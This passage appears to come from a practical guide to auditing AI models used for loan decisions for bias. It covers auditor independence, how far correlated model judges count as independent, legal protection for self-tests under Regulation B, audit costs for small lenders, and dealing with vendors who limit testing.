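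The experiment covered 473 factories. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some of the readings, according to 3ie, an organisation that publishes evaluations of development programmes. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. They reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most.

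A regulator could organise bias audits the same way, and rechecking could be cheaper because a second auditor can rerun saved files. The rerun would have to happen before the provider changes the model. Until such a system exists, a lender can adopt the safeguards that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. The auditor's fee should not depend on the result, the auditor should not sell the lender other services, and staff should wait before moving between the auditor and the lender. California's new registry of AI auditors is a step in this direction.

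Independence also depends on the auditor's tools. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI shares components with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside firm paid by the lender gets 2 for control, but 0 overall if it uses the audited model to judge denial letters that the same model wrote.

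Adding more judges from the same family helps little. If the mistakes of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above two. Adding a human reader from outside the lender does more to reduce shared mistakes.

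### Written findings as evidence in court

Lawyers may advise against testing because a report showing a gap could help someone sue. US lenders can keep self-tests confidential under Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, this protection covers drafts, working papers and the final report, and lenders keep it when they share results with an outside auditor. Correcting a likely violation is not an admission that one occurred.

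The protection covers only tests designed to check compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it does not apply to lawsuits brought solely under state law, such as a New Jersey claim. It also excludes comparisons of past approval rates, so the lender should write up the paired-input test separately from its approval-rate comparison and get legal advice before publishing either.

A lender that avoids the test still faces the risk, because a rejected applicant's lawyer may obtain the lender's records or test the same model. The lender would then have no evidence of its own.

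### Cost for small users

Computing is often the cheapest part of an audit. Agarwal and colleagues ran all 267,936 evaluations on a single graphics processor. If each of the lender's files took 3,000 tokens (word fragments) and the provider charged $3 per million tokens, one round of 7,000 pairs would cost about $126. Staff time for choosing files, checking altered texts and reading letters would cost far more.

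A small credit union could run 1,000 pairs with changed names. At a disagreement rate of 7%, this test would reliably detect a gap of about 2.3 points, so it could reveal a serious problem but would miss a small one. The credit union should state that limit instead of reporting that it found no bias. Small organizations that use the same product and prompt can also share a larger audit. If that is still too expensive, they can limit the model to tasks where a person checks every result.

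### Vendors who withhold access

Even if a vendor refuses to reveal its training data, hidden prompt or test results, the lender can run paired files through the product as an ordinary user and compare outcomes in its own records. A hidden prompt makes it harder to find the cause of a gap in outcomes, but the lender can still measure the gap.

Only the vendor can provide some facts, most importantly which version is running and when it will change. Before signing, the lender should ask for a fixed version, a version name in every reply, notice of changes, and permission to test the model and publish the results. Facchini found no promise of stability in public terms, although large customers may negotiate better ones. A small lender has less bargaining power, but it can compare vendors on these points or run an open model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. If a vendor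 prohibits all testing, the lender cannot show that it treats applicants equally and should not use the product to deny loans.
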